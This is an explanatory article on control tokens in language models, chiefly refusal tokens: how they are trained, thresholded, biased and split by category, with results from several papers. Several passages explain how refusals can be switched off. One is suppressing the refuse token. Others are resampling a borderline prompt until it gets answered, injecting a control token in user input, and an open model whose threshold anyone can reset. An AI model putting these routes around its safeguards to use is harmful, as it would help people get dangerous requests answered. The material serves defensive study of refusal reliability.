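# Control tokens that classify and steer language models: refusal, pause, think and function tokens

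## What a control token is and the two jobs it can do

A control token is a symbol that stands for a decision about the text that follows it, such as whether to refuse a request, work through a problem before answering, or call an outside program like a search engine. Developers invent the token and add it to a language model's vocabulary, the list of symbols the model can read and write. The token has no meaning until they train the model on examples where it comes just before the kind of text it stands for.

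After such training, the token can do two jobs. Its *classifying job* is to provide a score for the decision, which is the probability the model assigns to the token and is available before the model writes any of its answer. Its *steering job* is to change what the model writes once the token is in the text. A token can do either job without the other, and fairly small choices in training determine which jobs it does.

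### How a model picks the next token

A language model works on tokens, not letters. A program called a tokenizer cuts text into pieces from a fixed list, the vocabulary, which usually runs to tens or hundreds of thousands of items. Common words tend to be one piece and rare words several. For every item the model stores a vector of numbers, the input embedding. The network's layers transform the vectors of the text so far, and at the last position the model multiplies the resulting vector by an output matrix that has one row for each vocabulary item. Out comes one raw score per item, its logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

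p_i = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

Here τ is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can set. At τ = 1 the probabilities are the ones that training produced. As τ approaches 0, all the probability moves to the token with the highest logit. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding. In sampling, a program instead draws the next token at random according to the probabilities. Either way, the program adds the new token to the text and repeats the procedure.

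The choice between the two matters because sampling can produce the wrong control token even when the model ranks the right one first. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the same problem with a prompt asking for the capital of Australia. A well-trained model puts most of its probability on Canberra but leaves some on Melbourne, Sydney and other cities, so sampling will occasionally produce a wrong answer.

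Training also uses these probabilities. At each position in a training text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and training adjusts the model's weights to lower the total loss. Developers first train on a very large body of text (pretraining), then on a smaller set of example prompts and responses (supervised fine-tuning), which is often when control tokens are introduced. Chen, Hsu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Enhancing Function-Calling Capabilities in LLMs* that each next-token prediction is already a classification, with the vocabulary as the set of classes, so adding a control token makes one of those classes represent a decision that someone cares about.

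### What a new vocabulary item changes

A new token needs an input embedding so that the model can read it, and a new row in the output matrix so that the model can score it. *Vocabulary Expansion of Large Language Models via Kullback-Leibler-Based Self-Distillation* (2025) describes how the extra row enlarges the space over which the model spreads its probability. The two additions correspond roughly to the token's two jobs. The output row produces the score and the input embedding steers the model, though fine-tuning usually changes the rest of the network as well. Some models use a single matrix for both input and output. *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) notes that setting one row in such a model fixes both how it reads the token and how it scores it.

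Hugging Face Transformers, a widely used software library, by default draws the initial values of the new rows from a distribution around the mean of the existing embeddings, according to *Beyond Initialization Loss* (2026). *Grounded Token Initialization for New Vocabulary in LMs for Generative Recommendation* (2026) points out that using the mean itself gives all new tokens the same embedding, which erases any distinction between them. So a token for "refuse" and a token for "respond" start out nearly identical, and everything they later do comes from training. They also start out very improbable. A row that is the exact average of V existing rows gets the average logit, and because the exponential function gives more weight to above-average logits, the new token's probability is at most 1/(V + 1). With 100,000 items in the vocabulary, that is under one in 100,000.

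Developers can give a control token an initial meaning before training. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) starts each of its tokens, which only steer, as the average of the word embeddings of an instruction. The tokens stay near that meaning after training. For example, the vocabulary item closest to the token for French output was the word "French", with a cosine similarity of 0.44 to 0.52 (1 would mean the same direction, 0 no relation).

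The token also needs a place in the chat template, the fixed layout that turns a conversation into one sequence. Special markers, each a single token, open and close every turn. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, put a refuse token or a respond token at the start of each training response, directly after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The placement matters because the model only reads a token in the user's turn, but has to write one at the start of its own.

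### Two factors and a loss mask

Write x for the prompt, c for the control token and a for the answer. By the chain rule of probability,

p(c, a | x) = p(c | x) · p(a | x, c)

The factor p(c | x) is the classifying job: given this prompt, how likely is the refuse token? The factor p(a | x, c) is the steering job: given the prompt and the token, what answer follows? Either can be good while the other is bad. Suppose a prompt gives the refuse token a probability of 0.2, the model refuses 95% of the time after a refuse token, and it still refuses 10% of the time after a respond token. The overall chance of a refusal is then 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.27, and not 0.2. (The slippage is real. Jain and colleagues found that about 3% of the outputs with a refuse token went on to answer anyway.)

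A model with no control token makes the same kind of decision, but not visibly. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) expresses the model's next-token probability as a sum over hidden features of the text, such as whether the source is Wikipedia or Reddit, each weighted by how likely the feature is given the context. Whoever writes the context therefore controls the weights, and a few Reddit-like sentences can shift the model into Reddit's style. A control token moves the inference to one visible position, where a developer can read it or overrule it. Overruling it removes p(c | x) from the calculation, but the answer still depends on x through p(a | x, c), so the prompt can still counteract the token.

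Taking negative logarithms of the factorisation gives the training loss for one example:

loss = − log p(c | x) − Σ_i log p(a_i | x, c, a_1 … a_(i−1))

Only the term − log p(c | x) trains the model to match the control token to the prompt. If the developer applies a loss mask, a rule that leaves chosen positions out of the loss, and the mask covers the control token, this term disappears. The other terms don't change, so the model still learns to write differently after different tokens, and the tokens can still steer it. The softmax still produces a value for p(c | x), but training hasn't tied that value to the prompt. If anything, training lowers it, because the control token is a wrong answer at every position that stays in the loss.

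Fine-tuning commonly masks the system's and user's text and trains only on the assistant's response, so that the model learns to answer rather than to imitate users. With this mask, moving a control token from the end of the user's turn to the start of the assistant's turn is enough to make the token classify as well. A token can also classify without steering. *Koa-decision* (2026) trains a model to emit one label token and stop, so there is no later text to steer.

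Training on the token produces a score, but not necessarily an accurate one. With an ideal fit, p(c | x) equals the share of training examples resembling x that carry the token c, and that share depends on how many refusals the developer included. If the developer includes every refusal example twice, the odds of the refuse token double for every prompt, so there is no reason to assume that 0.5 is the right threshold.

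### Five ways to use the token

The simplest method is to sample the control token like any other. A developer can also set a threshold T and write the refuse token whenever its probability, p(c | x), exceeds T, which is the method Jain and colleagues study most. The developer can instead add a constant b, called a logit bias, to the token's logit before the softmax. Finally, the developer can disregard the probability and either force the token by writing it into the text or suppress it by preventing the model from generating it.

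These are more closely related than they look. Take two competing tokens, refuse with probability p and respond with probability 1 − p, and ignore the rest of the vocabulary, which is fair when every training response starts with one of the two. At temperature 1, the difference between their logits is the log of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). With a bias b on the refuse token, greedy decoding picks it when

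ln(p / (1 − p)) + b > 0

which rearranges to p > 1 / (1 + e^b). That is a threshold rule with T = 1 / (1 + e^b). Solving for the bias gives

b = ln((1 − T) / T)

A threshold of T = 0.5 is equivalent to a bias of b = 0, which is plain greedy decoding. T = 0.1 corresponds to a bias of ln 9, about 2.2, and T = 0.9 to a bias of about −2.2. Forcing the token is the limit where b goes to infinity and T to 0, and suppressing it is the limit where b goes to minus infinity and T to 1.

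A bias of b multiplies the token's odds by e^b, so a bias of 2.2 has about the same effect as nine copies of every refusal example would have had in the ideal fit above. Jain and colleagues describe the usual way to get a different refusal rate as training several models on different proportions of refusals. Setting a bias at run time takes much less compute.

The equivalence holds only for greedy decoding. For a prompt with p = 0.2, a threshold of 0.1 produces the refuse token every time. Under sampling with the matching bias, the odds of that token rise from 0.25 to 2.25, so its probability becomes 2.25 / 3.25, or about 0.69. The table gives the chance of a refuse token for a few other values of p, at temperature 1.

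| p of the refuse token | Sampling, no bias | Sampling, bias of 2.2 | Threshold of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2% | 16% | never |
| 0.05 | 5% | 32% | never |
| 0.2 | 20% | 69% | always |
| 0.5 | 50% | 90% | always |

This difference is serious for safety refusals. Someone who sends the p = 0.2 prompt five times under biased sampling has about an 84% chance of getting at least one respond token, while the threshold gives the same decision every time. Biased sampling also produces a refuse token on about a third of attempts at a p = 0.05 prompt, which the threshold would let through. Lowering the temperature brings biased sampling closer to the threshold. At τ = 0.5, the chance of a refuse token for the p = 0.2 prompt rises from 69% to about 84%.

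With more than two candidate tokens, a threshold and a logit bias are no longer equivalent, even under greedy decoding. If the refuse token has a probability of 0.08 and two other tokens have 0.46 each, a threshold of 0.1 rejects the refuse token. The corresponding bias of ln 9 raises its weight to 0.72, above the other two, so greedy decoding picks it.

### From politeness tags to predicted tokens

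Marking text to control a model's output is older than chat models. English has one word for "you" where German distinguishes the familiar *du* from the polite *Sie*, so a translation system often has to guess. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016), in *Controlling Politeness in Neural Machine Translation via Side Constraints*, labelled German film subtitles as polite, informal or neutral with automatic rules, and added a matching tag to the end of the English sentence in part of the training data. At test time the user picks the tag. On 2,000 sentences containing a form of "you", 18% of the translations came out polite without a tag and 86% with the polite one. (The paper's own figure is 96%, because it also counts neutral translations as compliant.)

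Sennrich and colleagues call the tags soft constraints. The system translated "You foolish boy" with the familiar form whichever tag it had, presumably because almost nobody says that politely. Here p(a | x, c) depends more on the sentence x than on the tag c. The system did not model p(c | x), since the tag was part of the input, and the paper leaves predicting politeness from the English text to future work.

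Keskar and colleagues did the same on a much larger scale with CTRL, a 1.63-billion-parameter model pretrained on 140 GB of text. Every training sequence began with a control code for its source. When the prompt was "A knife", the horror code led to a continuation with a scream and a spider, and the product review code led to "is a tool and this one does the job well". Because the control code always came first, the model had no earlier text from which to learn to predict it.

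CTRL's codes could also be used to classify text. Keskar and colleagues used Bayes' rule, p(c | text) ∝ p(text | c) p(c), to rank the sources that a finished text most resembles. "My landlord is suing me for unpaid rent" came out closest to a legal-advice forum. The method scores the text under each code in turn, and adding or removing a full stop could reorder the list. It classifies text that already exists, whereas a control token's probability is a forecast about text that the model has yet to write.

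*SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023), from the chip company Nvidia, uses separate models for classifying and steering. The first reads a prompt with its finished response and predicts seven scores from 0 to 9, for qualities such as helpfulness, humor and toxicity. The second learns to write responses from the same materials, but with the scores placed before the response and the loss applied only to the response. It therefore reads scores that a user sets but never learns to predict them.

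Its toxicity steering worked, but the effect was small. On 100 conversations chosen to provoke bad behaviour, raising the toxicity setting from 0 to the maximum of 9 steadily increased average toxicity, as measured by an automatic classifier, from 0.063 to 0.104. *HelpSteer2* (2024) later observed that the original method does nothing explicit to make responses match the requested scores.

Training a single model to write the token and then continue from it required a different setup. *Self-RAG* (2023) trained a model to generate its own special tokens, including one that signals a need to look up documents. The recent model by Castillo and colleagues predicts features of the next stretch of text and then conditions on those predictions, but it passes the features through a separate channel rather than in the text.

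### The claim of a shared design

Jain and colleagues end their paper by arguing that refusal tokens are one instance of a general pattern, in which the model first predicts what kind of answer is coming and then gives it. Their other examples are think and no-think tokens, pause tokens and the function tokens used in tool calling. They argue that all of these rest on the idea that a single made-up token can both classify, by bringing out information already in the model, and steer the text that follows.

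Their experiments cover refusal only. For the other tokens, the claim is an interpretation of other people's work, and there are reasons to doubt it even before looking at any results. If a user sets a thinking switch in the prompt, a standard loss mask would exclude the switch from the training loss, so the model would not be trained to estimate when thinking is needed. If a trainer inserts pause tokens at random, it is hard to say what decision their probability would measure. The claim therefore has to be checked separately for each token, by asking whether anyone trained the model to predict it, how well its probability tracks the decision, and how far the text that follows is consistent with it.

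## The refusal token: one token that decides whether to answer

The idea of a refusal token is older than the experiments on it. Chat models learn to refuse from examples in which the reply to an inappropriate request is an elaborate apology. In the LessWrong post *Thoughts on refusing harmful requests to large language models*, William_S (2023) proposed that developers put a special marker, SORRYDAVE, before every apology in those examples. (The name presumably alludes to the film *2001*, in which the computer HAL refuses an order from an astronaut named Dave.) The software around the model would remove the marker before the user saw the reply, and would never accept it in a user's input.

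Most of the benefits listed in the post come from having the probability of refusal as a number. A developer can refuse whenever that number is high enough, instead of sampling. In the post's example, a model with a 99% chance of refusing a request will still sometimes follow it. (Over 100 attempts, the chance of this happening at least once is about 63%.) A developer can also look for requests that the model answered despite a high probability of refusal, and for the users who send them. Two phrasings of the same request should get the same probability, so the developer could train the model to bring them closer together.

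The other benefit is steering. Preventing the model from generating the refusal token overrides the refusal, which helps testers learn what the model can do once somebody gets past its refusals. A company might also offer the override to trusted users who do defensive work.

The override is also the downside that the post admits: anyone with unfiltered access to the model can switch refusals off. William_S suggests that developers keep training the model to refuse without the marker, perhaps only for an important subset of requests. The marker's probability is then a lower bound on the probability of refusal. Write p for the marker's probability, r₁ for the chance of a refusal after the marker and r₀ for the chance of a refusal without it:

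P(refusal) = p · r₁ + (1 − p) · r₀

If the model always refuses after the marker, r₁ is 1 and the total can't fall below p. But the remedy deliberately weakens steering by raising r₀, because the more the model refuses without the marker, the less a developer gains by controlling the marker. The post also mentions a different defence for models in strangers' hands, which is to train them to give wrong answers that look real, so that an attacker has to spend effort checking them.

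One reader, eva_, objected in the comments that the probability of refusal means little while users can rephrase a request to avoid triggering the trained refusal. That seems right, because the score only predicts the model's own behaviour. A phrasing that gets past the refusal will usually lower the score too, so a low score doesn't show that a request is harmless. But the objection doesn't apply to the other uses, and eva_ agreed that users would be better off with an explicit flag than having to guess from the text whether a trained refusal had been triggered.

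### Refusals without a token

Later measurements support the worry about unlucky draws. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each across four temperatures from 0 to 1. Another language model labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts got more than one label. At temperature 1, five attempts produced different labels for 13% to 24% of the prompts.

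The unstable prompts were mostly ones where it's unclear what the model should do. In a closer look at Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen counted 89% of the requests for copyrighted material as unstable, but none of the 15 prompts about self-harm. Even greedy decoding gave varying labels for 5% to 12% of prompts, which Larsen attributes to rounding differences in the hardware and noise in the labelling. A threshold on a refusal token would remove the randomness of sampling, but rounding could still push a score very close to the threshold to either side.

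Without a refusal token, researchers have to measure the probability of refusal indirectly. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses the probability that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct will begin its reply with "I can't", summed over two kinds of apostrophe. About 88% of the refusals in a labelled set of 11,000 prompts begin this way. The score has an AUROC of 0.764, which means that a randomly chosen refused prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen answered one about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

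*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) instead adds up the probabilities of a list of openings, including "I cannot" and "I am an AI language model". The sum misses any refusal that starts differently. It also counts some answers as refusals, because "No," is on the list and can also start an answer. A trained refusal token represents all the ways of refusing with one vocabulary item.

A model can refuse consistently without a refusal token. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) has the model begin a greedy reply and compares its opening words with a list of refusal openings collected for that model. If they match one of these openings in full, the user gets the greedy refusal. Otherwise, the program discards the draft and samples a new reply at the developer's chosen temperature.

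They tested this on seven models at a very high temperature of 2. Ordinary sampling kept 91.9% of the refusals that greedy decoding gives, and the gated method kept 98.3%. Answered prompts took 2% to 4% longer. When ordinary sampling was repeated ten times per prompt, between 14.5% and 38% of the prompts that greedy decoding refuses got at least one coherent answer, depending on the model.

The gated method of Howard and colleagues has the same structure as a refusal token with a threshold. Both decide whether to refuse without random sampling, then sample the answer freely. The gated method needs a list of phrases and may take several steps to decide, whereas the token takes one. But the token requires fine-tuning the model, while the gated method works on existing models.

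### How Jain and colleagues trained the token

Jain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. The training data combined UltraChat, a collection of ordinary chat conversations, with about 10,000 refusals from CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should not simply carry out. Some of these requests are dangerous, while others leave out necessary information or ask for something a text model can't do. Every refusal began with the refuse token and every other response with the respond token. The researchers also trained a version with a separate refusal token for each kind of request.

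The training data also included about 1,000 contrast examples, harmless or answerable prompts that closely resemble prompts the model should refuse. *Refuse without Refusal* gives the pair "How do I shoot someone?" and "Where can I shoot a good photo?"

Contrast examples matter for classification because the rest of the data is too easy. Ordinary chat looks so different from CoCoNot's requests that a model can predict the refuse token from the topic, or from a single alarming word, and still have a low loss. On a contrast example, this shortcut produces a high loss. If a model gives the refuse token a probability of 0.99 on the photo question, its loss on the respond token is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, compared with about 0.01 on a prompt where the shortcut works.

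Contrast examples also help with steering. If the model can always tell from the prompt alone whether to refuse or answer, the token adds no information and the model can learn to ignore it. In contrast examples, the prompts are nearly the same but the responses differ, so the token is the clearest sign of which response to write. Jain and colleagues found that these examples made the model better at switching between refusing and responding according to the token.

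*Refuse without Refusal* reduces unnecessary refusals in another way. It splits the refusals in training data into the statement that the model won't help and the reasons why. Training on the reasons alone cut false refusals and preserved safety. This may be a problem for refusal tokens, since a refuse token is itself a bare statement of refusal. If stock phrases such as "I can't help with that" encourage a model to react to surface features of the prompt, a single token in front of them might do the same. Training on a refuse token followed only by reasons would test this, but nobody appears to have done it.

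### Results without a threshold

The test set had 1,379 prompts, and a language model judged whether each reply was a refusal. An error is either a false refusal, where the tested model refuses a prompt it should have answered, or a missed refusal, where it answers a prompt it should have refused.

The token helped even when Jain and colleagues set no threshold and let the model write whichever token it preferred. False refusals fell from 18.2% without tokens to 13.3% with them, and the F1 score rose from 0.918 to 0.940. With refusal as the outcome of interest, F1 is

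F1 = 2 · TP / (2 · TP + FR + MR)

where TP is the number of correct refusals, FR the number of false refusals and MR the number of missed ones. Rearranging gives the number of errors per correct refusal, which is 2 · (1/F1 − 1). So the model went from about 18 errors per 100 correct refusals to about 13.

That is a useful gain for two extra vocabulary items, but the test is small. Most of its prompts call for a refusal, so the difference of 4.9 percentage points amounts to far fewer than the 68 prompts it would be if all of them deserved an answer. F1 also ignores correct answers, so it measures how well the model refuses and is a poor guide to how helpful the model is on everyday prompts.

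One plausible reason the tokens help even when nobody intervenes on them is that they add a term to the training loss that depends only on the decision to refuse or answer. Without them, that decision is mixed up with the choice of opening words, and a reply that starts with "I" or "While" can still go either way. The tokens let training penalize the model directly at one position whenever it misjudges a prompt, and the rest of the reply can then draw on the decision.

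### Sweeping the threshold

More importantly, the method could give one trained model many refusal rates. Sweeping the threshold T means generating replies at a range of values, using the respond token whenever the refuse token's probability is below T, and recording both kinds of error at each value.

Sweeping the threshold T takes little compute. Under greedy decoding, T affects a reply only by determining which of two tokens is chosen, so two replies per prompt cover every possible threshold. For 1,379 prompts, that is at most 2,758 replies.

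As T rises, the model refuses less, so false refusals fall and missed refusals rise. If nearly all the prompts that deserve refusal score above the rest, some threshold will keep both error rates low, but where the scores overlap, lowering one error rate raises the other.

Jain and colleagues also tried thresholds on temporal questions, which the model should refuse if the answer postdates its training data. The best threshold was T = 0.1, but the false refusal rate, the share of questions the model refused when it should have answered, never fell below about 0.35 at any threshold.

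The floor probably helps explain the low threshold. If raising T hardly reduces false refusals, a low threshold catches more of the questions the model should refuse while adding few extra false refusals.

As for the floor itself, write F(T) for the share of answerable questions whose score exceeds T. The false refusal rate is then

F(T) · r₁ + (1 − F(T)) · r₀

with r₁ and r₀ as before, but measured on answerable questions. There are two ways for this to stay high as T rises. Some answerable questions may have scores so close to 1 that no practical threshold excludes them, which is a failure of classifying. Or the model may go on refusing after the respond token, so that r₀ is itself large, which is a failure of steering. Suppressing the refuse token on every question would tell the two apart, because F would then be zero and any refusals left over would be due to r₀.

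Temporal questions are understandably hard. A question about one year's election can look exactly like a question about the previous one, and the correct decision depends on where the model's training data ends. Dangerous requests, by contrast, tend to contain wording that indicates the danger.

### Whether the score can be taken at face value

A threshold of 0.1 has an obvious meaning only if the score is calibrated, so that, for example, about 80% of prompts with a score of 0.8 call for a refusal. Suppose a developer thinks a missed refusal is nine times as bad as a false one. For a prompt with score p, the expected loss is 9p for answering and 1 − p for refusing. Refusing is better when 9p > 1 − p, or p > 0.1. With a badly calibrated score, the developer would need a different threshold to get the same policy, and would have to find it by trial and error.

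Researchers usually measure calibration by sorting predictions into bins by score. They find the gap between the average score and the observed frequency in each bin, then average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight. The standard fix for poor calibration is temperature scaling. A developer finds the temperature τ that makes the probabilities best fit held-out examples, then divides the model's logits by τ. With τ = 2, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91 and a score of 0.01 becomes 0.09, so both move closer to 0.5.

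Temperature scaling can make the score better calibrated, but it leaves the order of the prompts unchanged. It can't improve the trade-off between false and missed refusals, because any threshold on the new score is equivalent to some threshold on the old one. With τ = 2, for example, a threshold of 0.1 after scaling is equivalent to about 0.012 before. A developer who picks T by sweeping has little need for calibration, but it matters if they pick T based on how harmful each kind of error is, or want to show the score to a human reviewer.

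Temperature scaling also can't fix a mismatch between the share of refusals in the training data and the share needed in real use. Jain and colleagues used data with about ten refusals for every contrast example. An ideal fit to those data gives a refusal score of 10/11, or about 0.91, to a borderline prompt that the model can't assign to either group. But most people who write about shooting or killing are photographers, programmers and the like. If only one in ten such prompts deserves a refusal, the right score is 0.1.

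Changing the odds from 10 to 1/9 means dividing them by 90, which takes a logit bias of −4.5. Temperature scaling can't make this shift, because with two competing tokens it always leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged. So good calibration on a test set with many refusals is weak evidence of good calibration in use. A developer would have to estimate how common bad requests are among the borderline ones and shift the score accordingly.

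A refusal token can classify questions even when no written refusal follows it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) studies models whose developers removed tokens on an unwanted subject from the pretraining data. To test how readily such models learn to refuse, it fine-tunes them to produce a refusal token for health questions and an ordinary written response to general instructions. The model trained on the filtered data refused health questions at a substantially higher rate than the unfiltered baseline. The pattern was much the same when the models learned to write their refusals in prose, so replacing the whole refusal with one token seems to have made little difference.

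### Whether the text follows the token

For the steering job, Jain and colleagues counted how often the reply matched the token at its start.

| Token at the start | Replies that refused | Replies that answered | Share matching the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| refuse | 1,019 | 29 | 97.2% |
| respond | 46 | 277 | 85.8% |

Overall, 94.5% of the replies matched the token. The refuse token was more reliable, since the model answered after about one in 36 refuse tokens but refused after about one in seven respond tokens.

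Some of the mismatches may come from labelling. Many of CoCoNot's requests call for a partial refusal, such as a reply that points out missing information and then offers what help it can. A judge could reasonably call that an answer even though the refuse token was right. The chat data may explain some of the 46 refusals after a respond token. If any refusals remain in UltraChat, they carry the respond token, and the model learns that a refusal can follow it. A prompt that looks dangerous enough can also outweigh the token, just as "You foolish boy" outweighed the politeness tag in the translation system of Sennrich and colleagues.

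The mismatches matter for monitoring. Of the 1,065 refusals, 46 had no refuse token, so a log of refuse tokens would miss about 4% of refusals. Of the 306 answers, 29 (more than 9%) came after a refuse token. William_S wanted developers to look at these cases, where the model leaned towards refusing but then answered.

They also affect the claim that the token's probability is a lower bound on the probability of refusal. With r₁ = 0.972 and r₀ = 0.142, a prompt with p = 0.5 has an overall refusal chance of about 0.56, which is above p. At p = 0.95 the overall chance is about 0.93, slightly below p. The bound fails once p exceeds roughly 0.84, because r₁ is a little less than 1. This calculation assumes the two rates are the same for every prompt, which they surely aren't, but it shows that the bound is only approximate at high p, where a safety team would most want to rely on it.

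However, high agreement is only limited evidence that the token steers the reply, because the model generated both from the same prompt. A model whose refusals depended only on the prompt would produce a table just like this one if its tokens predicted those refusals well. Showing that the token has an effect requires changing it while keeping the prompt fixed.

In the threshold sweep, some prompts switch from one token to the other as T moves, with everything else unchanged, and the refusal rate moves with them. This is the main evidence that the token steers the model. The sweep also suggests that 14% may underestimate how often the model would refuse after a forced respond token, because the 323 prompts in the bottom row are ones it was inclined to answer. Forcing the respond token onto prompts it was inclined to refuse is a harder test, and the floor in the temporal experiment may indicate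 how much harder.

A token can also steer refusals without classifying prompts. In *You Only Need One Single Token to Refine Safety Alignment*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) freeze a finished model and train only the embedding of one extra token, which can be as few as 4,096 numbers. Across nine models and ten datasets, this gave a better balance between safety and helpfulness. The token is a fixed prefix that the model never has to predict, so there is no probability to read or threshold to set. The prefix changes how the model treats all prompts, but the decision about each prompt stays hidden inside the network.

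### Consistency over repeated samples

Jain and colleagues also sampled five replies to each prompt and checked whether the model made the same decision each time. Consistency was 87% with the token and 81% without it. In Larsen's tests at temperature 1, between 76% and 87% of prompts kept the same label over five attempts, so the model without a token seems to have been fairly typical. The two sets of results are only roughly comparable, because Larsen used three labels and only harmful prompts.

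The gain is real but modest, which is expected when a program samples the token. If the refuse token has probability p, the chance that five independent draws all give the same token is p⁵ + (1 − p)⁵. This is 95% at p = 0.99 but only 77% at p = 0.95. So even when the refuse token is very likely, the five draws can disagree in about a quarter of trials.

With a threshold, inconsistency can come only from replies that don't follow the token, from rounding near the threshold or from the judge, so the method can probably do better than 87%.

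### Why users must not be able to write the token

William_S's rule that the marker must never appear in a user's input is needed because the model receives a single sequence of tokens, and a token has the same embedding whoever put it there. The model is trained to continue in line with the control token, so it may also follow one that a user inserted, which would let the user steer it. The developer's threshold doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to the token the model is about to write.

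The tokenizer has to provide the protection, before the text reaches the model. When a user types a control token's name, the tokenizer could convert it into the reserved vocabulary item, which alone has the trained meaning, or split it into ordinary pieces like any other text. By default, OpenAI's tokenizer library tiktoken does neither and raises an error, according to a copy of its source code hosted by GeneNetwork. The reason given in a code comment is that special tokens in a text could trick a model into unwanted behaviour.

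*StruQ* (2024) takes the same precaution against prompt injection, in which text that a model should treat as data, such as a web page, contains instructions for it. StruQ marks the parts of a prompt with reserved tokens instead of the written headings of a common format, and filters those tokens out of the data. It also removes the symbols that made up the headings, since a model may respond to an imitation of a marker too. A filter for refusal tokens likewise has to cover user messages, documents, search results and anything else that enters the sequence from outside.

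This is also a reason to add a true vocabulary item rather than use a special sequence of ordinary tokens, an alternative William_S left open. A sequence can still be scored by multiplying the probabilities of its parts. But the tokenizer can't distinguish it from the same characters typed by a user, so blocking typed copies depends on a text filter that catches every variant.

None of this helps once people can run the model on their own machines. Jain has posted the single-token model on Hugging Face, and anyone who downloads it can set the threshold to any value, including one at which the model never refuses. That hardly matters here, because this is an 8-billion-parameter research model and Jain has also posted a baseline whose name indicates training without refusal messages. The developer of a much stronger open model would have to train it to refuse dangerous requests even after a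 respond token, which would make the token less useful for correcting false refusals on prompts that only look dangerous.

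## Separate refusal tokens for separate reasons

A single refuse token covers replies that have little in common. CoCoNot sorts its requests into five categories, and Jain and colleagues trained one version of the model with a separate refusal token for each. This version begins each reply with one of those five tokens or the respond token.

| Category | What is wrong with the request | Example |
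|---|---|---|
| Humanizing | It treats the model as a person | "What did you have for breakfast?" |
| Indeterminate | Nobody can determine the answer | "How many birds were alive on 1 January 1900?" |
| Incomplete | It lacks information or rests on a false premise | "When did Amelia Earhart become a famous pastry chef?" |
| Safety | A helpful answer could cause harm | "Write a text that tricks my grandmother into sending me her bank password." |
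| Unsupported | It needs an ability the model lacks | "Transcribe the voice memo I attached." |

The Earhart question is a real CoCoNot prompt, reproduced in *VISTA* (2025), and the other four are invented. CoCoNot's model reply to it explains that Earhart was an aviator. *VISTA* excluded incomplete and indeterminate requests from its set of abstentions because CoCoNot's replies to them contain neither an explicit refusal nor an admission of ignorance. "Refusal" here therefore covers any reply that does something other than what the user asked.

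If a model has a single refusal token, a developer who suppresses it to reduce requests for clarification may also make the model more likely to help with crime. Separate tokens can let the developer adjust each behavior independently. For example, a company that gives its model audio input could suppress the token for unsupported requests and leave the safety token unchanged.

The training loss reflects the extra information. For an example in category k, the loss on the control token is

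− log p(c_k | x) = − log p(refuse | x) − log p(k | refuse, x)

where p(refuse | x) is the sum of the five refusal probabilities. A single refuse token trains the model only on whether to refuse. Category tokens also penalize it for getting the reason wrong.

They also make each score depend on how common its category is. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) drew on a pool of 6,526 CoCoNot requests, with 2,596 in the safety category and only 289 in the indeterminate category. If a model fit those proportions perfectly but couldn't tell which of these two categories a prompt belonged to, it would give the safety token about nine times the probability of the indeterminate token. A threshold that suits one token could therefore be far too high for the other.

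### Thresholds on a category or on the sum

Jain and colleagues use two kinds of rule to turn the six probabilities into a decision. A category threshold applies to whichever refusal tokens the developer selects:

1. Choose a set S of refusal tokens and a threshold T.
2. Find the token in S with the highest probability.
3. If its probability exceeds T, write that token.
4. Otherwise, write the most probable control token outside S.

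A sum threshold treats the five refusal tokens as one for the decision, then picks a reason:

1. Add up the probabilities of all five refusal tokens.
2. If the total exceeds T, write the most probable refusal token.
3. Otherwise, write the respond token.

Suppose someone asks a text-only model, "Is the painting in front of me any good?" The question assumes that the model can see, doesn't identify the painting, asks for a matter of taste and has no agreed answer. Let the model's probabilities be:

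| Token | Probability |
|---|---|
| respond | 0.40 |
| incomplete | 0.20 |
| unsupported | 0.17 |
| humanizing | 0.12 |
| indeterminate | 0.10 |
| safety | 0.01 |

With greedy decoding, the model writes the respond token, even though the refusal tokens' probabilities add up to 0.60. It also answers under the category threshold with all five refusal tokens selected and T = 0.5, because the highest refusal probability is 0.20. With a sum threshold of 0.5, it refuses with the incomplete token.

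If the developer selects only the humanizing and safety tokens and sets T = 0.1, the model writes the humanizing token because its probability, 0.12, exceeds the threshold. Two other reasons for refusing are more probable, so the user may get a refusal for a reason that fits the request less well.

Replacing one refusal token with five should, if anything, make a model refuse less under greedy decoding, because the refusal tokens split the vote. A single refuse token with probability 0.60 would make the model refuse. If five refusal tokens share that 0.60 equally, each has only 0.12, and the model picks the respond token at 0.40. In the extreme case, the model responds even when the respond token has just over a sixth of the probability.

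Without a threshold, the category-token model had a lower false refusal rate than the single-token model (11.6% vs. 13.3%) but also a slightly lower F1 score (0.935 vs. 0.940). On the same test prompts, fewer false refusals and a lower F1 score together mean that the model missed more of the refusals it should have made.

A sum threshold adds together the probabilities that were split among the refusal tokens. With all five tokens selected, it catches every prompt that a category threshold catches at the same T, because the sum is at least as large as any single token's probability. The largest of the five probabilities is also at least a fifth of the sum, so a category threshold of 0.1 catches every prompt whose sum exceeds 0.5.

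### What separate control achieved

In a case study, Jain and colleagues set a threshold of 0.1 on two of the five categories. F1 rose from 0.935 to 0.946, which means that errors fell from about 14 to about 11 per 100 correct refusals. The false refusal rate rose only slightly, from 11.6% to 11.9%, a difference of at most four prompts on a test of 1,379.

Applying the same threshold to the single token raised false refusals from 13.3% to 22.8%. This is an increase of 71%, though Jain and colleagues call it a doubling.

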